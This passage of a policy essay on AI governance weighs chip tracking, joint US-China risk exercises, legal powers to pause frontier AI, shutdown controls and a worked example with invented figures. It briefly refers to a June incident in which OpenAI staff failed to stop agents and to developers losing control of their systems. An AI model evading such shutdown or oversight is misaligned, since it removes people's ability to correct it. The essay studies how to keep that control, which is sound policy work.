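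That would not necessarily bring a treaty closer. Chinese officials may see chip tracking as a tool for holding their country back, and would have little reason to accept it unless it applied equally to American companies. If a single country controls the tracking, its government also gets information about everyone else's work, with no outside court or partner to limit how it uses that information.

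Joint exercises are less threatening because both sides could rehearse what they would reveal after an incident, and find out where their procedures fail, without opening a real laboratory. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that one Chinese scholar calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and favours technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, and shared terminology.

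### Preparing to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* calls on governments to develop ways to slow AI research without yet committing to use them. A government would need someone with the legal authority to order a pause, a rule about what evidence justifies one, and an exemption from competition law so that companies can stop together. Companies would need the technical ability to wind down training and withdraw models from customers who depend on them.

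These preparations have made little progress. In an October letter to California's governor, OpenAI backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. According to Broadband Breakfast, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, dismissed technical kill switches as redundant in a November paper. A company can already turn off its own servers, and a switch cannot shut down a stolen copy of a model. The failure at OpenAI in June was one of judgement, since staff knew about the agents and could have stopped them. Clear authority to shut systems down and an agreed trigger for doing so would therefore probably help more than a new switch.

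The US government's attitude is unclear. Trump has said that he and Xi both want regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. VOA reports that he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He could hold both views if he wants only national rules, which could include a power to pause.

Preparation appeals to optimists as insurance, because a government that can act quickly has less need for strict rules in advance. Pessimists may see it as a way to delay action. US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says this cannot wait until 2027. At level 8 of Martin's scale, governments never get the evidence that would trigger a pause. Being able to pause might also make companies more willing to develop AI closer to the point where it becomes dangerous.

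### How far the label holds

Even a small harm can determine whether a measure is worth adopting at every level of difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing to slow down lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if alignment is easy, 5 points if it is moderate and 2 points if it is very hard. If the emergency powers involved do harm equivalent to a 0.5-point increase in that risk at every level, preparing is worthwhile if alignment is moderate or very hard, but not if it is easy.

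| Belief in easy, moderate and very hard alignment | Expected benefit | Benefit after harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.53 points | 0.03 points |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.1 points | −0.4 points |

The first government should prepare, the second could reasonably prepare or refuse, and the third should refuse. Calling the measure "no-regret" would hide the third government's objection.

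Campaigners for a halt complain that the measures are too weak. Twenty-two countries adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Light measures would make matters worse if they used up the political will for these stronger ones. They could also build support for stronger measures, because a government that receives honest incident reports learns how often developers lose control of their systems.

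Governments can win over more optimists by reducing a measure's harm. A power to pause could apply only to the largest training runs, expire unless the legislature renewed it, and let companies appeal to a court. If these limits cut the harm in the example from 0.5 points to 0.05, even the government certain that alignment is easy would gain slightly from preparing. Chip tracking could cover only large data centres and record where chips are but not what people compute on them. These limits would make it less useful for enforcing a long halt.
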